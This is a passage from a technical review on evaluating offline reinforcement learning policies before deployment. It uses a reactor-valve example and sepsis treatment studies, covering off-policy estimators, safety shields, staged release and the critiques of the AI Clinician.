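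The choice of patients raises a further doubt. Ren and Liao say they follow the data pipeline of Komorowski and colleagues. According to Ji and colleagues, that code excludes patients whose vasopressors had stopped and who died within 24 hours of the end of their data, because they may have been receiving comfort care. If Ren and Liao kept this exclusion, many of the clearest cases of withdrawal were missing from the training data, but others could remain, including patients who died a few days later.

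Three further checks would help settle the question. One is to retrain MedDT without the previous doses, changing nothing else. Another is to use doctors' notes to exclude patients in comfort care and see whether the effect disappears. The third is to report each drug separately for all five seeds. Until then, the audit supports the narrower finding that one policy with a very low imitation error reduced its overall treatment when lactate rose, and that neither standard measure detected this.

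### Stress tests in simulators and learned models

A simulator can show what happens after the first bad action. The evaluator should start it in the situations at the top of the harm list, because random starts may never reach them. If the reactor is hot in 1% of decisions, a random sample of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of including none of those. The evaluator can also simulate a failed pump, a delayed temperature reading or a change in the feed, and record both whether the reactor crosses its limits and how close it comes.

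This works if the simulator includes the physics of the danger, which a simulator learned from the operator log may not. Suppose the hot reactor's temperature after an hour was 346 K with the valve 80% open, 349 K at 60% and 350.5 K at 50%. A straight line through these points predicts 358 K for a shut valve, which is below an alarm at 360 K, but the real reactor would run away. The policy would pass the simulated stress test because the simulator came from the same records as the critic and has the same gap.

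Learned simulators of robots, often called world models, can predict a safe outcome for an unsafe action that is missing from the logs. Seo and colleagues trained one on drives that never entered a forbidden rectangle. When they simulated a car driving into it, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. The prediction looked like an ordinary scene from the log, so a detector that checks only the predicted state can miss the problem.

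The evaluator can at least test a learned simulator by running the operators' own policy in it and comparing the results with the logs. Ji and colleagues did this with the clinicians' behaviour policy and found that the simulated stays were shorter than the real ones, which exposed the sudden endings before the learned policy was involved. A simulator that fails this test is unfit for judging any policy, but passing shows only that it can reproduce familiar behaviour.

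It also helps to record a simulated run as "unknown", rather than as a pass, if it goes through an unfamiliar transition. Seo and colleagues measured the benefit of a similar rule in a task where a simulated arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. Their software overrides the arm whenever a world model predicts a failure. Over 1,000 random starts, the policy failed 41% of the time without overrides, 30% with overrides based on the world model's predictions alone, and 20% when the software also treated uncertain predictions as failures.

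The remaining 20% is a lot of failures. Seo and colleagues point out that a world model can be wrong even about familiar transitions, so detecting unfamiliar ones can't remove every error.

### Learning safety costs from the log

Many offline methods try to avoid dangerous actions by learning a cost as well as a reward, and limiting the expected total cost of a run to a budget. In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) argue that this allows occasional violations, and that these methods struggle when the log has few or no unsafe transitions. The valve policy would exactly meet a budget of one runaway per 100 decisions.

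Haroon and Fleming (2026) found in *Certified Safety Curation* that such limits often fail. They tested 15 simulated robot tasks, each with a cost for unsafe behaviour, such as moving too fast or entering a hazard, and a budget of 20 or 25 per run. At matched budgets, three established methods with access to the cost of every logged step kept the average cost within the limit on only five, four and two tasks. Simply cloning the logged runs that stayed under budget succeeded on 12.

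The paper's own method needs less information. People say which of two short clips is safer, although here a program stood in for them. A value function learns from the answers and scores whole runs. The method keeps the runs with the highest scores, checks 200 randomly drawn runs for budget violations, and trains a policy to imitate the selected runs. It can also certify that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe, with at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate. The resulting policy was also within budget on 12 tasks, but the method could issue a certificate on only four.

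The certificate covers the training data, not the policy cloned from it. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Cloning only safe runs still gave an average cost of 36.8. Small copying errors can push a policy over the budget even when every run in its training data stayed within it.

Haroon and Fleming also checked whether agreement between independently trained value functions could identify the unsafe policies. They trained three value functions per task and compared how the three ranked the same 5,000 logged steps. Agreement was highest on Swimmer, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but the Swimmer policy was far over budget. Agreement was lowest on PointGoal2, a navigation task, at 0.79, and that policy was within budget, at 20.8 against a limit of 25.

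Only one of the nine policies in this comparison was unsafe, which is enough to show that agreement doesn't guarantee safety but not how often agreement is misleading. The comparison also used logged steps rather than the policies' own actions, where disagreement is more informative.

A policy that stays within budget on average can still exceed it in many runs. Across all 15 tasks combined, Haroon and Fleming's confidence bound put the chance that a run exceeds its budget at 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for cloning the whole log.

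Most operator logs contain no costs, but they may record when a supervisor or an interlock stopped a run. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) gives each stopped run a total cost of 1 and divides it among the run's steps. A model predicts, after each step, whether the run will end in a stop, and each step's cost is the change in that prediction. If the predictions for a stopped run are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the steps cost 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.2, and the last step receives an extra 0.1 to bring the total to 1.

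This reduced violations about fivefold in simulated highway driving and a simulated robot-arm task. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are statistical, not causal, so a high cost may reflect a dangerous situation rather than a dangerous action. For example, opening the valve wide on an overheating reactor could receive a higher cost because a shutdown followed, even if the overheating caused the shutdown.

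The training data also came from policies that ignored safety, some of them mixed with random actions, so collisions were common. The researchers measured the violation rates in 1,000 simulated episodes with true safety labels, which an evaluator with only a log doesn't have. The valve log contains no stops, so the method would give every step in it a cost of zero.

### States with no way back

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian et al., 2021) defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain, whatever anyone does next. A patient may spend hours in a dead end before dying, so the mistake often came before the last recorded treatment.

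To find dead ends, they train a value function $Q_D$ with no discounting and a reward of −1 for reaching a bad outcome, and 0 for everything else. For the true optimal function,

$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = p_{\text{dead end}} + p_{\text{immediate}} + p_{\text{later}}$$

The terms are the probabilities that action $a$ leads to a dead end, that it leads straight to the bad outcome, and that the bad outcome happens later through bad luck despite the best possible treatment. The sum is the lowest achievable risk after taking $a$, so $1 + Q_D^*$ is the best remaining chance of avoiding the bad outcome. A second function, with a reward of +1 for a good outcome, helps to confirm the result. Fatemi and colleagues then limit how often a policy may choose an action:

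$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

If shutting the valve causes a runaway 90% of the time, a policy may do it in at most 10% of hot states. This limit is too loose for a reactor, because a policy that reached it would cause a runaway in 9% of hot states. An action with a 50% risk would be allowed in half of hot states and could cause a runaway in 25% of them. The rule is more useful for ranking actions by risk than for deciding which ones to permit.

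Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to intensive-care patients with sepsis. They estimate that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. Because clinicians chose these treatments, a policy could copy them, stay within the support of the logs and still score well on agreement with clinicians. A search that covers only unfamiliar actions would miss them.

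The 12% is an estimate from the log, and it could be too high if clinicians gave certain treatments to patients who were sicker than the records show. It could also be too low, because value functions tend to overestimate value and so, here, underestimate risk. Fatemi and colleagues warn that this will cause their method to miss dead ends.

A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), looks for dead ends in a newer set of intensive-care records. Like the original, it includes deaths in every training batch so that the networks get enough examples of them. This can distort the estimated risk. If one of ten otherwise identical records ends in death, and training draws that record five times as often as each of the others, the estimated risk is 5/14, or 36%, instead of 10%.

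Intensive-care records contain many deaths, but a plant's log may contain no runaways. Without any negative rewards in the data, $Q_D$ would be zero everywhere, and shutting the valve on a hot reactor would appear to carry no risk. Plant engineers can often instead calculate the temperature above which even full cooling can't stop the reaction. The evaluator can then check the logged runs for habits that regularly bring the reactor close to that temperature, even if all those runs ended well.

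## Releasing the policy in stages

Even a thorough search leaves some actions unresolved, such as opening the valve to 55% on a hot reactor, which nobody in the log tried. Somebody eventually has to let the policy act, and a staged release gives it control gradually so that faults appear while people can still correct them.

| Stage | Who acts | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
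| Shadow mode | People | Faulty live data, strange proposals, changes in the plant since the log | Anything the policy's own actions would cause |
| Advice | People, who may follow the policy | Objections from staff, outcomes of accepted advice | Outcomes of refused advice |
| Narrow control | The policy, within limits | Drift and oscillation that the policy causes | States that the limits keep out of reach |
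| Wider control | The policy | Faults that other controllers had been correcting | Rare events |

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the policy computes actions from live data, but people keep control and software only records what the policy would have done. This exposes problems that don't appear in a cleaned-up log, such as a sensor reading that arrives five minutes late or a valve replaced since training.

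However, the operators still determine which states occur in shadow mode. Suppose a policy cools slightly too little, so that under its control the reactor would warm by 0.5 K an hour. After ten hours the reactor would be 5 K hotter, and the policy would be choosing actions in states the operators never produced. A year of shadow data would not show this, because the operator keeps bringing the temperature back to 350 K and each proposal looks nearly right.

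The recorded outcomes also result from the operators' actions. The record would pair each proposal to shut the valve on a hot reactor with the return from the opening the operator chose, so the evaluator has to read the proposals themselves.

### Advice that people may refuse

At the next stage, operators see the policy's proposal and decide whether to follow it. A high acceptance rate can overstate how good the proposals are, because people also accept advice when they are busy, assume the computer knows better, or would have to explain a refusal in writing.

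If 10% of all advice is bad, and operators accept 95% of good advice and 80% of bad advice, then 8.6% of the accepted advice is bad, so their review barely lowers the share of bad advice. The evaluator can measure deference by asking operators to write down their intended action before they see the proposal. On a training simulator, engineers can also insert bad advice deliberately and count how often operators follow it.

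Operators may follow the policy's advice mostly in easy cases, which would make outcomes look better when they accept it. Where it is safe, showing the advice in only a random half of cases gives a fairer comparison.

In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested a policy this way at a coal-fired power station. They trained it on one to two years of records from human operators, covering more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. They weighted the reward 80% toward combustion efficiency and 20% toward lower nitrogen oxide emissions.

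They trained the policy using a simulator learned from the same records. They discarded simulated steps where a small change in the input greatly changed the prediction, and reduced the reward for state-action pairs that were rare in the log. Before the plant tests, they compared the simulator's prediction errors with those of four other models and ran the learning algorithm on D4RL. Neither check measures the plant policy's value, and they report no off-policy estimate of it.

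For four of the five models in the simulator results, the reported root-mean-squared error is smaller than the mean absolute error, which is impossible for the same set of errors. The figures labelled root-mean-squared error may be mean squared errors.

In the plant tests, an operator followed the policy's recommendations for 1 to 1.5 hours at each of three power levels. Combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% above its starting value, while nitrogen oxides stayed fairly stable. These gains are small but valuable, because the researchers estimate that a 0.5% gain saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

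The design can't separate the policy's effect from ordinary fluctuation. There was no comparison run to show what the operators would have achieved in the same hour, and the highest point of a fluctuating curve is usually above its start. An hour is also too short to reveal slow damage to the boiler. The main protection was the operator, who could decline the policy's recommendations, but Zhan and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They say four plants have deployed the system, but give test results from only one.

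### How many trials a rare state needs

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a clean record:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the policy fails in at most 1% of hot-state decisions, the evaluator needs about 300 hot-state trials without a failure. Hot states make up 1% of the valve log, so this takes about 30,000 decisions in normal operation. At one decision every half hour, that is 625 days. If the policy fails in one of the 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 1.6%.

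Even the 1% bound is not strict. It allows one runaway in every 10,000 decisions, or roughly one every seven months.

The policy affects how often the hot state occurs. If it cools early and the reactor is hot in only one decision in 1,000, establishing the same bound takes 300,000 decisions, so a more careful policy is harder to test. If it lets the reactor run hot in one decision in 20, 6,000 decisions are enough, but a 1% failure rate in the hot state causes five times as many runaways. The evaluator should report both the frequency of hot states and the failure rate within them.

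If the policy never proposes shutting the valve in 300 hot-state shadow decisions, the evaluator can conclude that the policy would propose it in at most 1% of the hot states the operators produce. Shadow decisions don't count as trials of the reactor, because they don't test whether it stays safe under the policy's other actions.

### Lower bounds on value

Before handing over control, the evaluator may want more than an estimate of the policy's value. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to use data from one or more behaviour policies to calculate a lower bound on a new policy's value that holds with a chosen confidence. The simplest version treats each run's importance-weighted return as one observation. If these lie between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

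$$V(\pi) \ge \hat V_{\text{IS}} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the policy that always opens the hot valve to 50%, each of the 100 weighted returns is either 0 or 2.5 × 10 = 25. The estimate is 10 and the margin at 95% confidence is 3.06, so the lower bound is 6.94, which is below the operators' average of 9 in the same state. The policy is better than the operators, but certifying that with this inequality would take about 940 hot-state records.

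Long runs require far more data. If a weight can reach 87, as in the earlier 20-step example, a margin of 1 requires more than a million runs. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes a sharper inequality, tailored to importance-weighted returns, as the leading method at the time.

A bound can also handle the shut valve correctly if the analyst measures returns relative to the worst possible outcome. Plain importance sampling counts an unsupported action as zero, so if the engineers give −100 as the worst return, the analyst adds 100 to every return before weighting. The 9,900 ordinary records then count as 110 each and the hot ones as 0. The average is 108.9, or 8.9 after subtracting the 100. With 10,000 decisions the lower bound is about 7.6, well below the operators' 9.99, so the policy fails a test it would have passed with weighted importance sampling.

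This protection disappears if the analyst uses the worst return in the log as the floor. With a floor of 7, the estimate for the shut-valve policy is 9.97.

The guarantee also requires independent runs, correct behaviour probabilities, no hidden confounding, and a plant that still behaves as it did during logging. It covers one policy chosen in advance. If a team tests 20 inadequate policies at 95% confidence and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

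Bootstrapping gives tighter but approximate bounds. The analyst draws many new logs by sampling the original runs with replacement, estimates the policy's value from each, and takes a low percentile of the results. *Bootstrapping with Models* proposes two versions that use a learned model of the system. Training several models on the same full log is not a substitute for resampling. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) reports that this gave poor confidence intervals.

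### Keeping the operators' action where data are thin

Another approach, safe policy improvement, builds the guarantee into training. The aim is a policy that, with high probability, does at least about as well as an existing baseline. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) count how often each state-action pair appears in the data. Where the count is at or below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those above the threshold.

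Suppose the threshold is 30 records and the baseline is the operators' pooled behaviour. In the hot state, the 80% opening has only 20 records, so it keeps its probability of 0.2. The other 0.8 goes to the 50% opening, and the expected return rises from 9 to 9.4. Shutting the valve has no records, so it keeps its probability of zero. Under a variant that lets the policy drop actions with few records, the policy would always choose the 50% opening and its expected return would be 10, but the theorem does not cover that variant.

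Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a small grid of 25 states and four actions, using 100,000 random datasets. Ordinary offline learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, because even large datasets contained some actions only once or twice. Their method stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of repetitions, with slight exceptions for low thresholds and datasets of ten runs. Because the method is cautious, it improved less than ordinary learning did when the dataset was small and the baseline was weak.

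These results are more persuasive than the theorem. At 95% confidence and a threshold of 20, which worked well in the grid, the theorem allows a loss of up to about 128 minus the estimated gain, even though the highest possible return is 1. *More for Less* (2023), which works on tightening such guarantees, gives a sample-size formula by which reducing the allowed loss to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every state-action pair.

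When the operators are human, analysts must estimate the baseline policy from the log. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for this case, but they only guarantee performance close to the operators' average, which may be well below that of the best operator. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) relaxes the threshold to allow small departures from the baseline where records are few, though even a small probability of an untested action may be too risky when the policy controls a valve.

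### Adding a shield

"Safe" in this research means that the average return doesn't fall, so the method can keep the operators' dangerous habits. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this by adding a shield, a rule that removes actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state.

They first estimate the probability of each transition from the log and put an interval around it, with a half-width of

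$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}}$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of records and $\delta_T$ is the allowed chance of error for that transition. They then assume the worst probabilities inside the intervals and calculate, for each action, the best remaining chance of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one. The shield removes an action if the corresponding chance of failure is $\theta$ or more, even when operators took it often.

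Engineers have to supply the lists of unsafe states and possible transitions. If they list a runaway as a possible result of shutting a hot valve, the lack of records makes the interval as wide as possible and the shield removes the action. If they omit that transition, the method gives it a probability of exactly zero, so the protection comes from their list rather than from the log.

Thin data can also make the shield remove the wrong action. Suppose a runaway is possible at every opening and $\delta_T$ is 0.01. If the 50% and 60% openings each have 40 records with no runaways, the upper limit on their runaway probability is about 26%. For the 80% opening, with 20 records and no runaways, it is 36%. All three limits exceed $\theta = 0.2$, the threshold in three of the four experiments. When no action passes, the researchers' software keeps the action closest to the threshold and any others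 within a small margin. Here it would keep 50% and 60% and remove 80%, the opening that cools most. An exact calculation would give a limit of about 12% for 40 records with no runaways, and Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals are possible.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, without counting risks already taken. An action with just under a 20% chance of immediate disaster can pass if a safe route exists afterwards. A policy that took such an action ten times in a row would fail about 89% of the time.

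In four simulated tasks, each repeated 1,000 times, the shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones on small datasets. The gain was largest in a maze with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. But in one task, which used randomly generated systems, the shielded policies still scored slightly below zero on small datasets, which means they sometimes reached unsafe states.

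If a state does not appear in the log, the software estimates the baseline policy as a random choice among all actions. A plant should call an operator in that state rather than act on the estimate.

### Protection while the policy runs

Other safeguards work at run time, by changing or blocking the policy's action just before the equipment carries it out. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* trains a cost model $C(s,a)$ on logs from a simulated polymerisation reactor and moves each proposed action a little way downhill:

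$$a \leftarrow a - \eta_c \nabla_a C(s,a)$$

Here $\eta_c$ is the step size. The network's structure makes the cost convex in the action, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The correction therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global minimum. The study reports that the corrected policies stayed stable during a start-up and two product changes.

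A convex cost can still be wrong. Reversing the sign of the valve's straight-line critic gives a cost of $0.1x - 15$, which is convex and lowest when the valve is shut, so the correction would push the valve closed. Requiring convexity also rules out some correct costs. In the earlier example of drivers who pass an obstacle on either side, a convex model must give driving straight into the obstacle a cost no higher than the average cost of the two swerves.

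A safety filter replaces the policy's action only when that action breaks a rule. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which keeps updating its shield as new data arrive, substitutes the permitted action with the highest learned value. If a filter forbids valve openings below 5% and the straight-line critic picks the substitute, the valve goes to 5%. Engineers can instead fix the substitute in advance, such as 80% open on a hot reactor, so that it doesn't depend on the critic.

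The last safeguard is to return control to the operator or the old controller. This works only if the handover comes early enough. If the reactor warms by 2 K a minute and full cooling can't bring the temperature back down once it passes 380 K, a handover at 370 K leaves five minutes, and the operator may need most of that to understand the situation. Operators may also have little practice in such states, because they normally act before the reactor reaches them. An automatic controller that keeps adding up past errors while the policy is in charge may make a large, sudden correction when it takes over.

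The evaluator therefore has to test the policy, filter and fallback as one system. The filter changes the actions, which changes the states that follow, so an agreement score or value estimate for the unfiltered policy doesn't describe the system that will run. Tests should start from the states in which the filter intervenes and record whether the fallback recovers. The evaluator should also track the intervention rate, because a rising rate may mean the policy is getting worse while the outcomes still look good.

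### From four cooling units to all of them

A Chinese data centre provides the most detailed example of a policy gradually gaining direct control. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two server rooms on 15 and 20 months of records. The records came from conventional controllers, so they cover a narrow range of actions. The policy sets each cooling unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes.

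The researchers chose among candidate policies by estimating their value offline and inspecting their proposed actions without carrying them out, though they don't publish those results. They also built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where methods could fail safely. Under a stricter temperature limit of 22°C, conservative Q-learning saved energy but let the room get too warm in six-hour trials, while the researchers' own method stayed within the limit.

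In the real rooms, the data centre's operator at first allowed the policy to control only four of the 10 or 11 units. It later allowed six and then all of them. Efficiency here is the energy the cooling units use as a percentage of the energy the servers use, so lower is better:

| Room | Old controllers, May | Policy on 4 units, May | Policy on 6 units, September | Policy on all units, October–November |
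|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.32–4.42 | 3.62–3.68 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| B | 6.03–6.04 | 5.16–5.19 | 5.06 | 4.85 |

The reported savings of 14% to 21% come from these figures. The autumn percentages use a baseline from May, so seasonal changes could account for part of them. Tests in October and November compared the hours before and after the policy took over. They also showed a clear drop in both rooms, while server load and water temperature stayed steady. The savings cover only the units in the rooms. The policy tends to use more cold water and less fan power, but the researchers found no noticeable change in the pumps that supply the water.

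In more than 2,000 hours of operation, no cold aisle exceeded the 25°C limit. Treating that time as 83 independent days gives an upper bound of 3.6% (3/83) on the chance of a violation per day. Dividing 3 by the roughly 24,000 five-minute decisions would give a far too optimistic bound, because those decisions are far from independent. Even the 3.6% bound is optimistic, because the number of units under the policy's control changed during that time. In a two-week comparison, the old controllers also stayed below 25°C.

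While the policy ran four units, the rest stayed on their old controllers and could make up for some of its mistakes. That made the first stage safer but less informative about full control. Later, the remaining safeguards included filters for bad sensor data and a rule that averaged the policy's last five outputs. The averaging slows emergency responses. If the policy raises a fan from 40% to 90%, the fan first goes to 50% and takes another 20 minutes to reach 90%. Zhan and colleagues describe no automatic return to the old controllers.

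### The evaluation record

Before each stage, the evaluator should write down what the team claims about the policy, the evidence for each claim, the states the evidence does not cover, and the conditions for stopping. Here is an invented record for a policy that opens the hot valve to 50% and otherwise copies the operators:

| Claim | Evidence | Not covered | Return control if |
|---|---|---|---|
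| It never opens the hot valve less than 50% | 300 hot-state decisions in shadow mode, none narrower: at most 1% | Temperatures above any in the log, failed sensors | It proposes a narrower opening |
| The hot reactor stays safe at 50% | 40 logged decisions without a runaway: at most 7% if independent | Shifts without operator B, who made all 40 decisions | The temperature is still rising after ten minutes |
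| It earns more than the operators in the hot state | Estimate of 10 against 9, but a lower bound of 6.94 | Unrecorded differences between the operators' cases | The average over 50 hot-state decisions falls below 9 |
| An operator can take over in time | 20 simulator drills without a failure: at most 14% | Night shifts, several alarms at once | A takeover lasts more than five minutes |

The evidence doesn't establish the third claim at 95% confidence, and the second depends entirely on one operator. So the team could justify letting the policy give advice, or take control while B is at the panel, but not letting it run unattended.

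The team should set the stopping conditions before seeing any results and name someone with the authority to apply them. The record should also identify the exact version of the policy, filter and fallback. The data-centre system's owners can retrain the policy every few months on new logs, and each retrained policy needs its own record. Those logs increasingly contain the policy's own actions. After the policy has had full control for a year, the latest log may contain almost no human decisions on a hot reactor, leaving the next evaluator with little to compare the policy against.

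## One case through every check: dosing for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Every few hours, clinicians decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as choosing a target blood pressure, giving fluid until the patient stops improving, and starting vasopressors if that is not enough. Clinicians still disagree about the right balance between the two and treat patients differently, so their records form a large mixed operator log. Researchers have tested policies trained on such records with almost every check that doesn't require treating a patient.

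### The records and the claim

Much of the later work criticises or builds on the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They used records of 17,083 admissions to one American teaching hospital, with 48 variables per patient, in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours. The policy chooses one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each is no treatment, and the other four fluid levels are 1–50, 50–180, 180–530 and more than 530 ml per four hours. The only reward comes at the end, positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not, and a policy's value lies between −100 and 100.

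They built 500 versions of the policy, each from a different grouping of patients into states. They evaluated each version by weighted importance sampling on a held-out fifth of the admissions and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound. Then they tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. The median estimate of its value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians.

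Ignoring discounting, a policy under which a share $m$ of patients die has a value of $100(1-2m)$, so the estimated value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died before discharge. If the estimate were right, different doses of two long-established treatments would prevent about half of those deaths.

The best of 500 versions can score well by luck, but testing it on records from the second set of hospitals largely removes this worry, because those records were not used to choose it.

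On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and presented this as further validation.

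### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the standard checks on policies they trained themselves. They used 19,275 sepsis patients from the database that Komorowski and colleagues had used for training, and the same 25 kinds of action. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, were co-authors. Because the tested policies were not the AI Clinician's, the faults the paper describes may not be present in the AI Clinician, but the methods are close enough for the warning to apply.

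The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure how badly the organs are failing. No clinician would accept this, but it follows from the data. Clinicians treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Suppose 60% die. With rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, aggressive treatment has a value of −20. If almost nobody in that state went untreated, the estimated value of no treatment depends on the algorithm's default assumption, and a default of 0 makes no treatment look better than aggressive treatment.

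This is the same problem as the shut valve, but with patients. The AI Clinician's average error, if it is an error, is in the opposite direction, towards more vasopressor. The trajectory inspection described earlier found the same tendency in a reconstruction of the AI Clinician.

The actions available to a policy also affect what it recommends. When Gottesman and colleagues let a policy decide only whether to ventilate patients, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared once the policy could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

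The way patients are grouped can change the recommended treatment. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements into 100 clusters, trained a policy, and repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. Two policies choosing at random among 25 actions would agree 4% of the time. A patient's recommended dose therefore depended heavily on the random starting point, and checking one policy's score would not reveal that.

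### Mortality against distance from the recommended dose

A popular check is to plot patients' mortality against the difference between the dose they received and the dose the policy recommends. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an early example by Raghu and colleagues, in which mortality was lowest where the two doses were the same. The curve is usually U-shaped, but this doesn't by itself show that patients do best when clinicians follow the policy.

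Gottesman and colleagues drew this curve for their learned policy and got the expected U. They got the same shape for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

The never-treat policy shows why, because it always recommends zero and the distance from its recommendation is therefore the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the distance. The plot reflects how ill the patients were, and a policy that would leave the sickest untreated looks as good as any other.

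The other policies resemble the never-treat policy because of how researchers divide doses into levels. Each level above zero holds a quarter of the doses given, and most doses are small compared with the few very large ones. On a plot wide enough to show the large doses, recommending one of the lower levels looks almost the same as recommending nothing. The AI Clinician's fluid plot, for example, extends to 1,200 ml in each direction, but three of the five dose levels are 180 ml or less.

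The AI Clinician's figures suggest that the patients whose treatment matched the policy were mostly the healthier ones. Clinicians gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the policy would have given none 70% of the time, so both doses were zero at least 53% of the time. The doses matched 58% of the time, so nearly all the matches were at zero. We would expect patients who don't need a vasopressor to survive more often, whatever the merits of the policy. Komorowski and colleagues compared their policy's estimated value with that of a random policy and a zero-drug policy, but their mortality plots show only the AI policy.

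Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding these plots. An evaluator who has to read one should at least ask for the never-treat curve on the same axes.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Off-policy evaluation should do better because it is designed to correct for the clinicians' choices. Gottesman and colleagues tried four estimators based on importance weights, two of them doubly robust, along with a fitted model of the patients. They repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of the data.

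The two estimators that don't normalise their weights gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The fitted model gave about 70, which is within that range but still impossible in practice. Rewards in this study shrink by 5% per four-hour step, and the average stay is 13 steps, so a policy that saved every patient would score about 51. To score 70, it would also have to get patients out of intensive care after about seven steps. The clinicians, whose patients had a mortality of 21%, score about 30.

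The weighted estimators' failure was harder to spot because their estimates were believable. The weighted doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the clinicians' policy, but Gottesman and colleagues point out that it uses the fitted model and so inherits some of the model's upward bias. With a weighted estimator that used no model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared, and a policy of never treating anyone appeared to perform best.

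An invented example with a single decision per patient shows how this can happen:

| Patients | Untreated | Died untreated | Treated | Died treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 mild | 400 | 20 (5%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| 200 severe | 0 | – | 200 | 80 (40%) |

Mortality under the clinicians' policy is 12%. For the never-treat policy, weighted importance sampling gives each of the 400 untreated patients a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of zero, which produces an estimated mortality of 5%. No severe patient contributes to that estimate. The only sign of this is that the average weight is 0.8 instead of 1.

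In real records the problem is worse, because each weight is a product over the whole stay. Gottesman and colleagues found that of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. They call this number the effective sample size, but the usual formula would give a smaller one unless all 25 weights were equal. These patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps (about 15 hours), compared with 13 steps (52 hours) for all patients. Clinicians have fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay, so the records with non-zero weights are mostly short.

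Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy that always takes the clinicians' most common action in each state, which is the closest a policy without randomness can get to current practice. Even under this policy, only 167 of the 3,855 patients had a non-zero weight. The researchers suggest letting the policy recommend several treatments with different probabilities, which keeps more patients in the estimate and leaves the final choice to the clinician.

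### Criticism and replies

Jeter and colleagues (2019) critique the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* They argue that medical machine learning is so complex, and its datasets so large, that researchers have been able to make claims with relatively little oversight. The AI Clinician's creators later published a more detailed account, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, after several other researchers had reviewed their work.

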